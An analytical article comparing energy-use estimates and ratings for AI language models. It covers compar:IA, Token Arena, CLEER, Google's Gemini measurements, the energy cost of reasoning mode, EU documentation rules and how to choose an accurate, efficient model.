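Models of the same size and type therefore get the same figure. All six dense models with 70 billion parameters are listed at 658 mWh per 1,000 tokens. One of them, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, typically writes far longer answers, but the ranking doesn't show that difference because it compares energy per token.

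compar:IA's estimates for medium-sized dense models seem reasonable. It estimates that a dense 32-billion-parameter model uses 118 mWh per 1,000 tokens, or 0.42 J per token. Chung and colleagues measured 0.15 to 0.31 J per token for a model of that size, counting only the GPU. The estimates for mixture-of-experts models seem less accurate. compar:IA estimates 83 mWh per 1,000 tokens for Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which means the dense model uses 1.4 times as much energy. Chung and colleagues measured a ratio of 3.56 between two Qwen models of these types and sizes.

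The page's explanation also states incorrectly that Llama 3 405B uses ten times as much energy as GLM 4.5, a mixture-of-experts model. The figures in the table (9,134 and 1,892 mWh) differ by a factor of 4.8.

Some gaps in estimated energy use are too wide for such errors to explain. In June 2026, the highest-ranked open-weight model had 675 billion parameters, a satisfaction score of 1,137 and an energy estimate of 4,134 mWh. A 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model scored 1,114 with an estimate of 84 mWh, about a fiftieth as much. People slightly preferred the larger model, but the uncertainty ranges of the two rankings overlap.

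### Estimates for commercial services

Many companies offer the same open-weight model as an online service. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tested 78 such services and found that the same model can perform quite differently depending on who runs it. Nineteen offered gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy among these services ranged from 41.5% to 51.0% on competition mathematics, and speed ranged from 248 to 2,988 tokens per second. The less accurate services mostly used compressed versions of the model.

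Gao and colleagues have no access to the companies' data centres, so they estimate the energy:

energy per token = rated chip power × share of that power in use × data-centre overhead ÷ tokens per second

They assume a 70% share unless a company publishes its own figure, and by default they assume no savings from skipping unneeded calculations. Under these assumptions, energy per correct answer varied by a factor of 6.2 among the 19 services.

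Energy estimates based on rated power are often too high. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* found that assuming full rated power gave estimates up to 4.1 times the measured energy, so assuming 70% of rated power would still give estimates up to 2.9 times the measured energy.

The speeds are a bigger problem. The highest estimate for any of the 19 services was 0.62 J per token, so a service generating 248 tokens a second could have drawn at most 154 W. A single H100, rated at 700 W, would draw 490 W under the 70% assumption. The formula must therefore use some other speed, probably the total for all users, which outsiders can't observe.

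Token Arena's figures for energy per correct answer are even harder to believe. The lowest is 6.2 J. Its lowest energy per token is 0.18 J, so a 6.2 J answer could contain at most 34 tokens, and a reasoning model needs far more than that for a hard problem. Yang and Armour measured 1.5 Wh, or 5,400 J, for each correct answer that gpt-oss-120b gave on competition mathematics. Token Arena's accuracy and speed tests are useful for comparing services, but its energy figures are not reliable enough to use for choosing an efficient one.

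No developer had published a comparison of the energy use of its closed models by September 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). That month the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released estimates under the name CLEER. The group's chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, co-led AI Energy Score while at Salesforce.

The company measured more than 20 open-weight models with different chips, batch sizes and software settings. It then estimated each closed model's energy use from the figures for the open models with the most similar performance. Google runs Gemini on chips it designed, which outsiders can't test in this way, so the Gemini estimates start from a figure Google published.

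Estimated energy use differed by a factor of more than 30 between models on the same task. Release date had no meaningful relationship with energy use, as Yang and Armour also found for open-weight models. Price was an imperfect guide, because the cheaper of two models had the higher estimated energy use in about one comparison in five.

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses the same number of tokens for every model, so a model that writes long answers looks more efficient than it would be in use. Its totals also include energy for the server, idle machines and cooling, so they aren't comparable with the GPU-only figures from AI Energy Score or ML.ENERGY.

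### Which ratings were current in late 2026

CLEER was the only one of these ratings with a release in the second half of 2026. compar:IA updated its ranking on 16 June. In May, Gao and colleagues published the first version of Token Arena, which they designed to test services continuously. ML.ENERGY released version 3.0 in February.

AI Energy Score planned an update every six months, but the second came ten months after the first, and there is no sign of a third. Its *Submission Portal* was still online in July 2026, with instructions for submitting open and closed models. The leaderboard remains useful for older models, especially small classifiers, but it doesn't list the language models of 2026.

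### Why the figures for reasoning differ

Ratings and studies differ widely on how much more energy a model uses with reasoning mode on. Even press reports on AI Energy Score's second release disagreed. On 4 December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) gave an average of 100 times more. The next day, Metz and Bass (2025), in *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff*, gave 30 times more. The sentence is otherwise the same in both versions, and the later one doesn't explain the change. The definition of the comparison evidently stayed the same, so someone most likely corrected the average.

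Even the lower average seems at first to conflict with the leaderboard, because the multiplier is more than 30 for each of the five class A models that the project tested both ways.

| Model | Reasoning off, Wh per 1,000 queries | Reasoning on | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.83 | 547 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.39 | 11,811 | 343 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 4.20 | 1,479 | 352 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18.42 | 9,462 | 514 |
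| SmolLM3-3B | 18.35 | 12,791 | 697 |

The average is lower because it compares two groups of models, and the group without reasoning includes models that have no reasoning mode. For example, a small model that uses 20 Wh without reasoning and 10,000 Wh with it has a multiplier of 500. If the only other model is a large one that uses 600 Wh and has no reasoning mode, the average without reasoning is 310 Wh, so the ratio between the groups is only about 32.

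Chung and colleagues found a 25-fold difference between hard problems with reasoning and ordinary conversation without it, but that comparison changed both the task and the reasoning mode. Yang and Armour found a 3.7-fold difference when the same models answered the same questions with reasoning on and off.

As with Luo and colleagues' low figure, the energy multiplier from reasoning depends heavily on how long the answers are with reasoning off. Suppose a model writes 7,000 tokens with reasoning on and energy per token stays the same. The multiplier is 350 if its answer with reasoning off is 20 tokens long, 10 if it is a 700-token chat reply, and 3.5 if it is a 2,000-token worked solution.

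The AI Energy Score figures fit the first case. SmolLM3 used about 66 J per query without reasoning and about 46,000 J with it. An H100 draws at least 122 W once a program has started using it, so each answer without reasoning took about half a second at most, while 46,000 J would run the chip at that power for over six minutes. In Chung and colleagues' tests, the average answer to a hard problem had 6,988 tokens, about 10 times as many as the average chat answer, which had 717. Many of Yang and Armour's questions, such as those on mathematics and programming, call for long answers even without reasoning.

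Running one request at a time greatly raises the energy per answer, but it probably doesn't raise the multiplier, which is the ratio of energy per answer with reasoning on to energy per answer with it off. Energy per token is then about the same with reasoning on or off, so the multiplier is close to the ratio of the answer lengths. On a chip filled with requests, long answers also use more energy per token, which roughly doubled the multiplier for Qwen 3 32B, from 11 to 23. Chung and colleagues would probably have found a lower multiplier if they had run one request at a time.

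**Output budget.** Yang and Armour limited answer length, which lowered their multiplier because models stopped using energy when they reached the limit. Raising the limit increased energy use on hard benchmarks by a factor of up to 6.1. An increase of that size would raise a model's multiplier from the average of 3.7 to about 23, if its answers with reasoning off stayed the same.

The factor of 3.7 is therefore the best guide for someone deciding whether to turn on reasoning for hard questions with a similar limit on a busy server. The multiplier can be in the hundreds when reasoning stays on for questions that need only a few words in reply, such as who won a particular match.

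## What the comparisons say about running a real service

Most benchmark figures count only the energy the chips use. A real service uses more electricity, and its hardware also costs money. A few companies have published figures from live services, and Google's are the most detailed.

### Google's measurement of Gemini

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 Wh (864 J) of electricity in May 2025. They all work at Google, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

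Google measured the energy drawn by the power supplies of the machines that run Gemini over a day or longer, then divided the total by the number of prompts in that time. The total includes energy used by the smaller models that sort prompts and pass them to a main model.

| Part of the system | Energy per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| CPU and memory in the same machines | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
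| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and power distribution | 0.02 Wh | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | |

Google's total is about 1.7 times the energy of the working chips. Another company's ratio could easily be higher. Google's data centres use only 9% more electricity than the machines inside them, while the Sustainable AI Group assumes 45% more for an average American data centre. With 45% overhead, Google's total would be about 0.32 Wh per prompt, or 2.3 times the energy of the chips.

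Elsworth and colleagues also calculated the figure using a benchmark's method, counting only the chips' energy, and only in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. They got 0.10 Wh. The models and prompts were of the same kind, so the 2.4-fold gap comes entirely from what they counted and where.

Neither figure includes training, data storage, the internet connection or the user's device. Both cover text prompts only, so they are of little use for estimating the energy needed to generate images or video.

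### Figures from other companies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, but he gave no method. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed having any figure but noted that much was missing from it. Sasha Luccioni, who worked on AI Energy Score at Hugging Face, argued in Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* that a rigorous answer would be a range.

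Altman's figure is plausible. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) had already concluded that the popular figure of 3 Wh was probably about ten times too high. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), last updated in June 2026, responds to the 3 Wh claim by pointing to independent analysis.

Microsoft researchers reached a similar number in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*. They multiplied a server's power by the time it takes to generate an answer, then added the data centre's overhead. For illustration, a server with eight H100s that draws 7.1 kW and generates 2,300 tokens a second uses about 3.1 J per token. A 300-token answer then takes about 930 J, and a 20% overhead brings it to 0.31 Wh.

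That is also their median for open-weight models with more than 200 billion parameters, though the middle half of their simulated queries ran from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. For long reasoning answers (a median of 5,000 tokens), the median was 3.91 Wh. They used Nvidia's published speeds for full servers and held the speed constant for very long answers, which probably makes the 3.91 Wh figure too low.

The French developer Mistral published emissions instead of energy use. Elsworth and colleagues cite its figure of 1.14 g of carbon dioxide equivalent for a 400-token answer from its Large 2 model, compared with 0.03 g for Google's median prompt. Much of that gap may come from accounting, because Google subtracts the clean electricity it buys, which lowered its average 2024 emissions from 345 g to 94 g per kWh.

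Berget AI, a small Swedish provider, lets customers see the estimated emissions of each request, according to its announcement *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026). A typical request to Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, emits about 0.4 g in Sweden and 3.2 g in Texas on identical hardware. If the Texas emissions come entirely from electricity at about the American average of 0.35 kg per kWh, the request uses roughly 9 Wh, nearly 40 times Google's median. Berget AI's customers may well send much longer requests than Gemini users do.

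### What a median hides

Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini and ranked the models by that average. Google's median is the average for the model that served the middle prompt in this ranking, not the middle value among individual prompts.

In a hypothetical service, a light model answers 60% of prompts at 0.24 Wh each, a medium one answers 30% at 1 Wh, and a heavy reasoning model answers 10% at 10 Wh. The median prompt uses 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 1.44 Wh, six times as much. If the heavy model's energy use doubled, the service would use 69% more electricity, but the median would stay the same.

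The median can also change sharply after a small change in how prompts are split between models. If the light model's share of prompts rose from 49% to 51%, the median would fall from 1 Wh to 0.24 Wh. Google's median fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute most of the fall to better models, but some of it could be due to this effect.

They defend the median because a few very long prompts, or prompts sent to rarely used models, would distort an average. The median is a fair way to tell a user how much electricity an ordinary question uses. But to work out the electricity for the whole service, we would need the mean and the number of prompts, and the paper gives neither.

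In the Microsoft estimate, the median query uses 0.31 Wh. At a billion queries a day, that would come to 0.31 GWh, or about 0.41 GWh with the 31% allowance for spare servers, networking and uneven demand. The simulated total is higher, at 0.73 GWh, which implies a mean of about 0.56 Wh per query before the allowance. If one query in ten gets a long reasoning answer, the total rises to 1.7 GWh and those queries account for about 60% of it, though the median query is still a short one.

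### Why closed models can't go on the measured frontiers

Yang and Armour could place models on a score–energy frontier because they measured score and energy use on the same questions. But Google's figure covers a mixture of models and prompts of unknown length, and nobody has scored that mixture on a benchmark.

Elsworth and colleagues plotted energy against scores from Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. On their chart, Llama 3.1 70B appears at about 580 prompts per kWh in one project's test and about 3,600 in another's, a sixfold gap. Gemini appears at 4,167 or 10,000, depending on the measurement boundary. They suggest that open models are probably not on the frontier, but the chart can't settle that when results for the same model vary this much.

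Comparing only the energy used by the chips doesn't help much either. Google's figure is 0.14 Wh, or 504 J, while the open-weight models that Chung and colleagues tested used an average of 184 J per chat answer. Google's models may be larger or write longer answers, or its chips may be less fully used. The published figures don't show which of these explains the difference.

The alternative is to use an estimate. The Sustainable AI Group's CLEER ratings put the energy use of the most capable closed models, such as Anthropic's Opus, at nearly four times that of light ones, such as Haiku, on average. The ratings are useful for a rough choice between tiers, but because CLEER matches models by performance, an unusually efficient closed model could get an ordinary rating.

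### Electricity is a small part of the cost

Yang and Armour compared four kinds of hardware, assuming enough of each to match the speed of one RTX PRO 6000 workstation card. The chips cost roughly $24,000–34,000 second-hand. The electricity to run them continuously for a year costs $500–1,700 at $0.20 per kWh.

If the chips last four years, they cost $6,000–8,500 a year, so electricity makes up 6–22% of what the two cost together. This leaves out cooling, maintenance and the rest of the server, so it's a rough guide.

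An efficient model therefore saves money mainly by freeing chip time. If two models draw the same power and one uses half the energy per answer, that model also finishes in half the time, so the operator needs half as many chips. A slower, low-power chip can save electricity without reducing the number of chips needed. The GB10 desktop chip that Yang and Armour tested draws much less power than the workstation card but takes much longer to finish.

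People who rent a model pay a price per token instead, which covers hardware, electricity, staff and profit. In *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, Wickham (2026) estimated that his own use of Kimi K3 took 0.14 kWh of electricity per million tokens, most of them cached input. He paid $0.69 per million tokens. At $0.20 per kWh, the electricity would cost about 3 cents, or 4% of that price.

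Wickham's energy figure is probably too high. He raised the server's power by 10% because it is busy only 75% of the time, and he also cut its output to 75%. The 10% was already the extra energy per token at that load, so he counted the idle time twice. Correcting this gives about 0.10 kWh per million tokens.

### Idle hours and waiting users

Wickham assumes that a GPU draws about 30% of its full power at idle. If u is the share of its capacity in use, then

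energy per token, compared with a full chip = (0.3 + 0.7u) ÷ u

The purchase price doesn't fall at all when the chip is idle, so the hardware cost per token grows faster, as 1 ÷ u.

| Capacity in use | Electricity per token | Hardware cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 4 |
| 5% | 6.7 | 20 |

It is hard to keep chips fully used when users expect quick answers, because the operator has to run smaller, less efficient batches and keep machines ready for a surge. Google's idle machines account for only 10% of its total energy use, partly because it moves models between machines as demand changes, which a company running one model for a single office can't do.

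Some of the loss is avoidable. *Energy use of AI inference* cites a system that cut energy by more than half by adjusting its settings to how quickly each answer was needed. Work that can wait until night, such as sorting a day's documents, needs no spare capacity.

### An example: 10,000 forms a day

An insurer wants a model to read 10,000 claim forms a day and fill in the date, place and amount. It can rent a small model or a large one. Correcting each wrong form takes a clerk three minutes and costs $1.50. All the figures are invented except the overhead ratio of 1.7, which is Google's.

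| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Chip energy per form | 100 J | 1,000 J |
| Price per form | $0.0002 | $0.002 |
| Forms wrong | 10% | 6% |
| Electricity per day, with overheads | 0.5 kWh | 4.7 kWh |
| Model bill per day | $2 | $20 |
| Clerk's time per day | $1,500 | $900 |
| Total per day | $1,502 | $920 |

The large model uses ten times as much electricity as the small one but saves the insurer $582 a day. It costs $18 more to run and avoids 400 mistakes, so it is worth the money whenever a mistake costs more than 4.5 cents. If a simple program could fix most mistakes for a cent each, the small model would be cheaper.

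Retries make less difference here. If the software can detect a wrong form and try again with the same chance of success, the small model needs an average of 1.11 attempts per correct form and the large one 1.06. The energy per correct form rises to 111 J and 1,064 J, so the ratio barely changes. In practice, a model may misread the same smudged date every time, in which case retrying uses more energy without correcting the form.

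Suppose instead that the insurer runs the model on its own H100. The chip draws about 700 W when busy, which implies that the small model finishes the day's forms in 24 minutes and the large one in about four hours. If the chip stays on with the model loaded, it draws 122 W for the rest of the day, the idle figure that Vadari measured. It then uses 3.2 kWh a day with the small model and 5.2 kWh with the large one. The gap shrinks from tenfold to 1.7-fold because most of the electricity in the small model's case is used while the chip is idle. If the forms can wait for an overnight run, the insurer can switch the machine off afterwards and restore the tenfold saving.

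### The worldwide estimate

Da Silva Barros and colleagues estimate that choosing efficient models worldwide would cut AI's energy use by 27.8%, saving 31.9 TWh in 2025 and 106 TWh in 2028. They estimate that energy use would rise by 111% if everyone used the best-performing model instead.

The calculation first uses downloads and website visits to estimate how many people use each model. It then switches everyone who uses a model larger than the efficient one for that task to the efficient one, and keeps everyone else on their current model. Finally, it averages the savings across tasks, weighted by downloads, and applies the result to forecasts of data-centre electricity use.

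Average utility rises by 4% in this scenario because some popular models are both larger and worse than the efficient one. This is the most persuasive part of the estimate, since people who still run an old, large model out of habit could save energy without losing performance.

The 111% figure adds little independent evidence because it appears to follow from two other figures in the same study. The efficient scenario uses 0.722 times as much energy as is used now, and efficient models use 65.8% less energy than the best ones. Using the best models would therefore take 0.722 ÷ 0.342 = 2.11 times the current energy, an increase of 111%. Any error in the first two figures carries over to the third.

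### What if downloads don't match use?

Usage data for most models is private, so da Silva Barros and colleagues used Hugging Face downloads and, for closed models, website visits estimated by the traffic-analysis company SimilarWeb.

Automated downloads distort download counts. A website visit can include one question or fifty, and visit counts don't show which model answered. They also leave out use by companies whose software calls a closed model directly.

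These errors matter because the saving depends on how many requests now go to large models. If a task's large model uses four times as much energy per request as its small one and handles half the requests, moving them all to the small model saves 60% of the task's energy. The saving is 23% if the large model's true share is a tenth, and 73% if it is nine tenths.

Averaging across tasks can introduce a larger error, because a download of a text classifier counts as much as a download of an image generator. Luccioni and colleagues found that generating an image takes over 1,000 times as much energy as classifying a text. Suppose classifiers make up 90% of downloads and 1% of energy, with a possible saving of 20%, while generators make up the rest, with a possible saving of 60%. Weighting by downloads gives a total saving of 24%, but the real saving would be nearly 60%. If the two savings were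 swapped, weighting by downloads would overstate the total by the same amount. The study's savings for single tasks range from 1% to 98%, so the choice of weights matters a great deal.

The total that the percentage applies to is uncertain too. A saving of 31.9 TWh at 27.8% implies that the world's AI used about 115 TWh. By the Microsoft estimate, ten billion text queries a day, a tenth of them long, would use about 6 TWh a year. The difference would have to be due to other work, such as image generation, agents and the systems that choose advertisements and videos, or to forecasts that are too high. None of the study's 14 tasks covers choosing advertisements or videos, so there is no evidence that the 27.8% applies to them.

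### Reasoning and agents

The estimate represents text generation with two models from mid-2024, InternLM2.5 and Qwen2, neither of which has a reasoning mode. The smaller one used 77% less energy. In Yang and Armour's tests, turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. At that rate, if the small model had a reasoning mode and users turned it on to make up for the lost accuracy, it would use 85% as much energy as the large model does without reasoning.

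Agents have a larger effect. The Sustainable AI Group estimates that, for the same model, a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy agent session uses over 100 times as much. Wickham spent $5,871 on coding agents in about six months. He estimates that they used about 1,200 kWh, assuming that energy is proportional to price, which is doubtful across different models. With the corrected rate, the estimate is about 860 kWh, as much as 3.6 million median Gemini prompts use.

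Download counts and a story-writing test don't measure how often an agent fails. Agents could make the true saving larger, because they use so much energy, or smaller, if small models fail more often on long jobs.

### Does cheaper use lead to more use?

The worldwide estimate assumes that people send the same number of requests after switching. Economists use the term "rebound effect" for the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper. A saving of 27.8% disappears if use rises by 39%, because 0.722 × 1.39 is about 1.

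Google's recent history fits the objection. Its energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Yet Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's electricity use reached a record in 2025, even though its data centres had become more efficient. Brandt (2026) reports in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that Google's operational emissions fell by 2% that year, while Axios reports that total emissions reached a record. Both can be true because the operational figure excludes suppliers' emissions.

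This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth. People might have taken up AI just as fast with less efficient models, and then Google would have used even more electricity. To find out, we would need to know how strongly use depends on price, which none of these figures measure.

The Microsoft researchers accept that rebound can happen but are more optimistic about total energy use. They cite a 1999 forecast that the internet could use half of America's electricity by 2010, when data centres peaked at about 2%. A 2015 forecast put data centres at 8,000 TWh worldwide by 2030, and the researchers estimate current use at 600–800 TWh. Yang and Armour cite a higher projection from the International Energy Agency, from about 415 TWh in 2024 to more than double that by 2030, but this is still a small fraction of the 2015 forecast.

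These failed forecasts are good evidence that efficiency can absorb a lot of growth, but weak evidence against rebound, because cheaper computing may be one reason that use grew so much. In the researchers' own scenario, longer answers likewise cancel out the efficiency gains. When a tenth of a day's billion queries are long, the gains cut the day's energy use from 1.7 to 0.8 GWh, which is still slightly more than the 0.7 GWh that a billion ordinary queries would use without any gains.

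Rebound probably varies with the kind of work. The insurer has 10,000 forms to process each day whatever the model costs, but a programmer with a cheaper agent may well run three at once. When chips are scarce, a company that frees some chip time will often give it to other work, so the data centre gets more done but uses no less electricity.

### What the EU requires developers to record

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to include each model's energy consumption in its technical documentation. A provider that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

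The Act doesn't specify how to measure energy use in service. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules, was published in July 2025 and includes a documentation form. Providers use the form to report training energy in megawatt-hours, but for inference they report only the number of arithmetic operations on a task they describe. The reason given in the form is that inference energy depends on things other than the model. That is true, but operation counts are a poor guide to joules, and two providers can pick different tasks.

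The public doesn't see these figures. Providers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, and the authorities must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to a separate set of documents, which doesn't have to include energy use. The only summary that providers must publish covers the training data.

Providers of free, open-source models with public parameters are exempt from the documentation duty, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk. Outsiders can measure the energy use of most of these models. For closed models, the authorities can ask for a training energy figure and an operation count, but customers must rely on estimates.

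## Choosing a model that is accurate enough and cheap to run

Choosing a model from a table of scores and energy figures requires a rule. Four rules are in common use, and each can lead to a different choice.

### Four rules on the same nine models

In *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*, Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026) ran nine open-weight language models on 913 questions from seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They measured the GPU energy of each answer on an Nvidia A100 and subtracted the chip's idle power. The two DeepSeek-R1 models reason before they answer. The last two columns are calculated from these measurements.

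| Model | Accuracy | Energy per answer | Accuracy points per joule | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 18.9% | 92 J | 0.21 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42.2% | 110 J | 0.38 | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41.4% | 117 J | 0.35 | No |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 51.2% | 220 J | 0.23 | Yes |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 42.2% | 258 J | 0.16 | No |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.0% | 282 J | 0.23 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 297 J | 0.19 | No |
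| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 79.1% | 4,128 J | 0.02 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 73.5% | 5,112 J | 0.01 | No |

The highest ratio of score to energy belongs to Gemma 2 2B, which gets 58% of the questions wrong.

One way to choose a model is to take the one that uses the least energy among those that reach a minimum score. That model is Qwen 2.5 3B for a minimum of 50%, Qwen 2.5 7B for 60%, and DeepSeek-R1 8B for 75%. The 5% rule that da Silva Barros and colleagues use works the same way but minimizes parameter count instead of energy.

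A weighted score that gives energy and accuracy equal weight picks Qwen 2.5 7B, once both are on the same scale.

The last rule is to draw the Pareto frontier and use judgement to choose from it. Five models are on the frontier, and someone for whom mistakes are serious would choose DeepSeek-R1 8B.

The choice of model also depends on the test questions. Siddiqui and colleagues also ran the nine models on 2,050 other questions from the same benchmarks. On those, Qwen 2.5 7B is the best choice by the ratio, the 50% minimum and the weighted score.

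### Why a bare ratio rewards a useless model

Yang and colleagues give the example of a program that labels every photograph "goldfish". ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so the program is right about once in a thousand photographs, but it uses almost no energy. If it uses a millionth of a joule per photograph, it scores 100,000 percentage points of accuracy per joule. A real classifier that is right 80% of the time and uses 0.2 J per photograph scores 400.

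The ratio of score to energy fails because a score can't go above 100%, while energy can fall almost to zero. Yang and colleagues therefore set a minimum accuracy.

Dividing accuracy by parameter count can also make a much less accurate model look better. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares models at working out what a user's message is asking for. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters has an accuracy of 0.548 per billion parameters, compared with 0.21 for the 3-billion-parameter version. But the smaller model is right only about 27% of the time, while the larger one is right 63% of the time.

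### The weighted score

The preprint of *The Hidden Joules* combines accuracy and energy in one formula:

score = 100 − (W × E/N + (1 − W) × (100 − A))

A is the model's accuracy in percent, E is its energy use, and N is the highest energy use among the models compared. W is a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks, and a higher W gives more weight to energy. A model with 100% accuracy that used no energy would score 100.

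The accuracy penalty, 100 − A, runs from 0 to 100, but the energy penalty, E/N, runs only from 0 to 1. With W at 0.5, the weighted accuracy penalty can reach 50 points, while the weighted energy penalty can reach only half a point.

In the table above, the formula as printed gives DeepSeek-R1 8B a score of 89.1 and Qwen 2.5 7B a score of 82.0, although DeepSeek uses 15 times as much energy. DeepSeek stays ahead of Qwen until W passes 0.95. Multiplying E/N by 100 corrects the scale and changes the scores to 49.2 and 79.2. Qwen then ranks first for any W between about 0.17 and 0.87. The published formula may be missing this factor of 100.

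The corrected formula's scores still depend on which models are in the list, because the list determines N. Adding a tenth model that used 50,000 J per answer would shrink every other model's energy penalty to about a tenth of its size. With equal weights, DeepSeek would then beat Qwen 85.4 to 81.7, although neither model had changed. Keeping N fixed prevents this.

W is also hard to choose. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) instead measures both errors and running costs in dollars. That is still a weighted score, but someone who knows what a mistake costs can work out the weight.

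### From the frontier to a choice

The frontier shows how much extra energy each step up in accuracy requires, but it doesn't determine which model to choose. The next table divides the extra energy of each step by the extra share of correct answers.

| Step along the frontier | Extra accuracy | Energy per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B to Gemma 2B | 23.3 points | 78 J |
| Gemma 2B to Qwen 3B | 9.0 points | 1,220 J |
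| Qwen 3B to Qwen 7B | 12.8 points | 480 J |
| Qwen 7B to DeepSeek-R1 8B | 15.1 points | 25,500 J |

Anyone willing to move from Gemma to Qwen 3B should go on to Qwen 7B, because the second step uses less energy per point of accuracy gained. The 50% accuracy minimum selects Qwen 3B, although Qwen 7B scores 12.8 points higher for another 62 J per answer. A weighted score never selects Qwen 3B, whatever the value of W, even for someone whose chip has no room for the 7B model.

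The last step uses a lot of energy for each extra right answer but adds little cost. At $0.20 per kWh, 25,500 J of electricity costs about 0.14 cents. If electricity is only 6% of the combined cost of chips and power, the lowest share in Yang and Armour's hardware comparison, each extra right answer still costs less than 3 cents.

*Tug of Watts* favours scores that combine energy and accuracy because they also rank the models off the frontier. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues argue for reporting energy and accuracy separately, since a single number hides the trade-off. For most users, the best method is probably to set a minimum accuracy, take the lowest-energy model that meets it, and check whether the next model on the frontier improves accuracy for little extra energy.

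### A procedure

1. Define the task and estimate what a mistake costs, including the time somebody needs to find and fix it. web.dev's *Choose a small, efficient model* (2025) recommends trying the largest available model first, to find out whether the task is possible at all.

2. Build a test set from your own cases, with the right answers, and include awkward ones. Private cases are also less likely to be in a model's training data. The set has to be large enough to separate the candidates. If a model scores around 50%, the margin of error is about 13 points with 60 cases and 5 points with 400.

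3. Set the minimum score before looking at any results. The error rate of the current method, such as a clerk or an older program, is a good starting point.

4. Shortlist models of several sizes, with at least one mixture-of-experts model. If the labels are fixed, add a small trained classifier. web.dev suggests testing from the smallest model upwards and keeping the first that passes. That saves effort, but the smallest model that passes isn't always the one that uses the least energy, so it's worth testing one or two more.

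5. Measure energy on the intended hardware, at the expected load and with answers of normal length. The Green Software Foundation's *Use right-sized and energy-efficient AI models* also recommends tests that match the target environment, and Chung and colleagues offer free software for measuring energy under realistic service conditions. Software meters are imprecise. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues cite an error of 5% for Nvidia's power readings and up to 40% for CodeCarbon, a popular tool, so a gap of a few percent between two models means little.

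6. Try reasoning mode off first. Yang and Armour found that configurations without reasoning held most of the places on their frontiers. If the model fails without reasoning, try a larger model without reasoning before turning it on. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) reports that on mathematics, engineering and computer science questions, a plain 8-billion-parameter Llama matched or beat a 1-billion-parameter one that reasoned step by step, and used 40–60% less energy.

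7. Choose the lowest-energy model that passes, and repeat the test when promising new models appear. Testing uses energy too, as the Green Software Foundation points out, but usually not much. Running five models on 400 cases at 1,000 J per answer takes 0.56 kWh. If the new choice saves 200 J per request, it repays that after 10,000 requests.

A few excessively long answers can distort the energy average in step 5. Llama 3.1 8B used an average of 297 J per answer on Siddiqui and colleagues' 913 questions but 3,177 J on the other 2,050. Much of the difference came from one mathematics benchmark, where the average was 571 J on the first set and 16,106 J on the second. Capping answer length limits this distortion.

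### An example: questions about a World Bank report

Sasha Luccioni's Hugging Face post *Bigger isn't always better* follows much of this procedure. Her test used three long reports, including the World Bank's annual report for 2024. A program generated 60 questions about each report, nine models answered them, and another language model compared the answers with reference answers. These are five of the results for the World Bank report.

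| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Estimated energy, 60 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 54% | 381 Wh |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 53% | 78 Wh |
| Phi-4 | 14.7B | 53% | 11 Wh |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8B | 40% | 1.9 Wh |
| Command R+ | 104B | 23% | 295 Wh |

Phi-4 scored within one question of the largest model and used about a thirty-fifth of the energy. The ratio rule would again lead to a worse choice, Phi-3 Mini, which got 60% of the questions wrong. Command R+ has seven times as many parameters as Phi-4 but scored less than half as high.

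The energy figures are estimates, equal to the chips' rated power multiplied by the running time. The largest model took five times as long as Phi-4 on hardware with about seven times the rated power. Chung and colleagues found that such estimates can be up to 4.1 times too high. If the largest model's estimate were that much too high and Phi-4's were accurate, the largest model would still have used more than eight times as much energy.

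Some of the other figures look inconsistent. Qwen2.5-72B took about the same time on each report, but its estimated energy use is 16 Wh for the World Bank report and 63–66 Wh for the other two, which implies a fourfold difference in assumed power.

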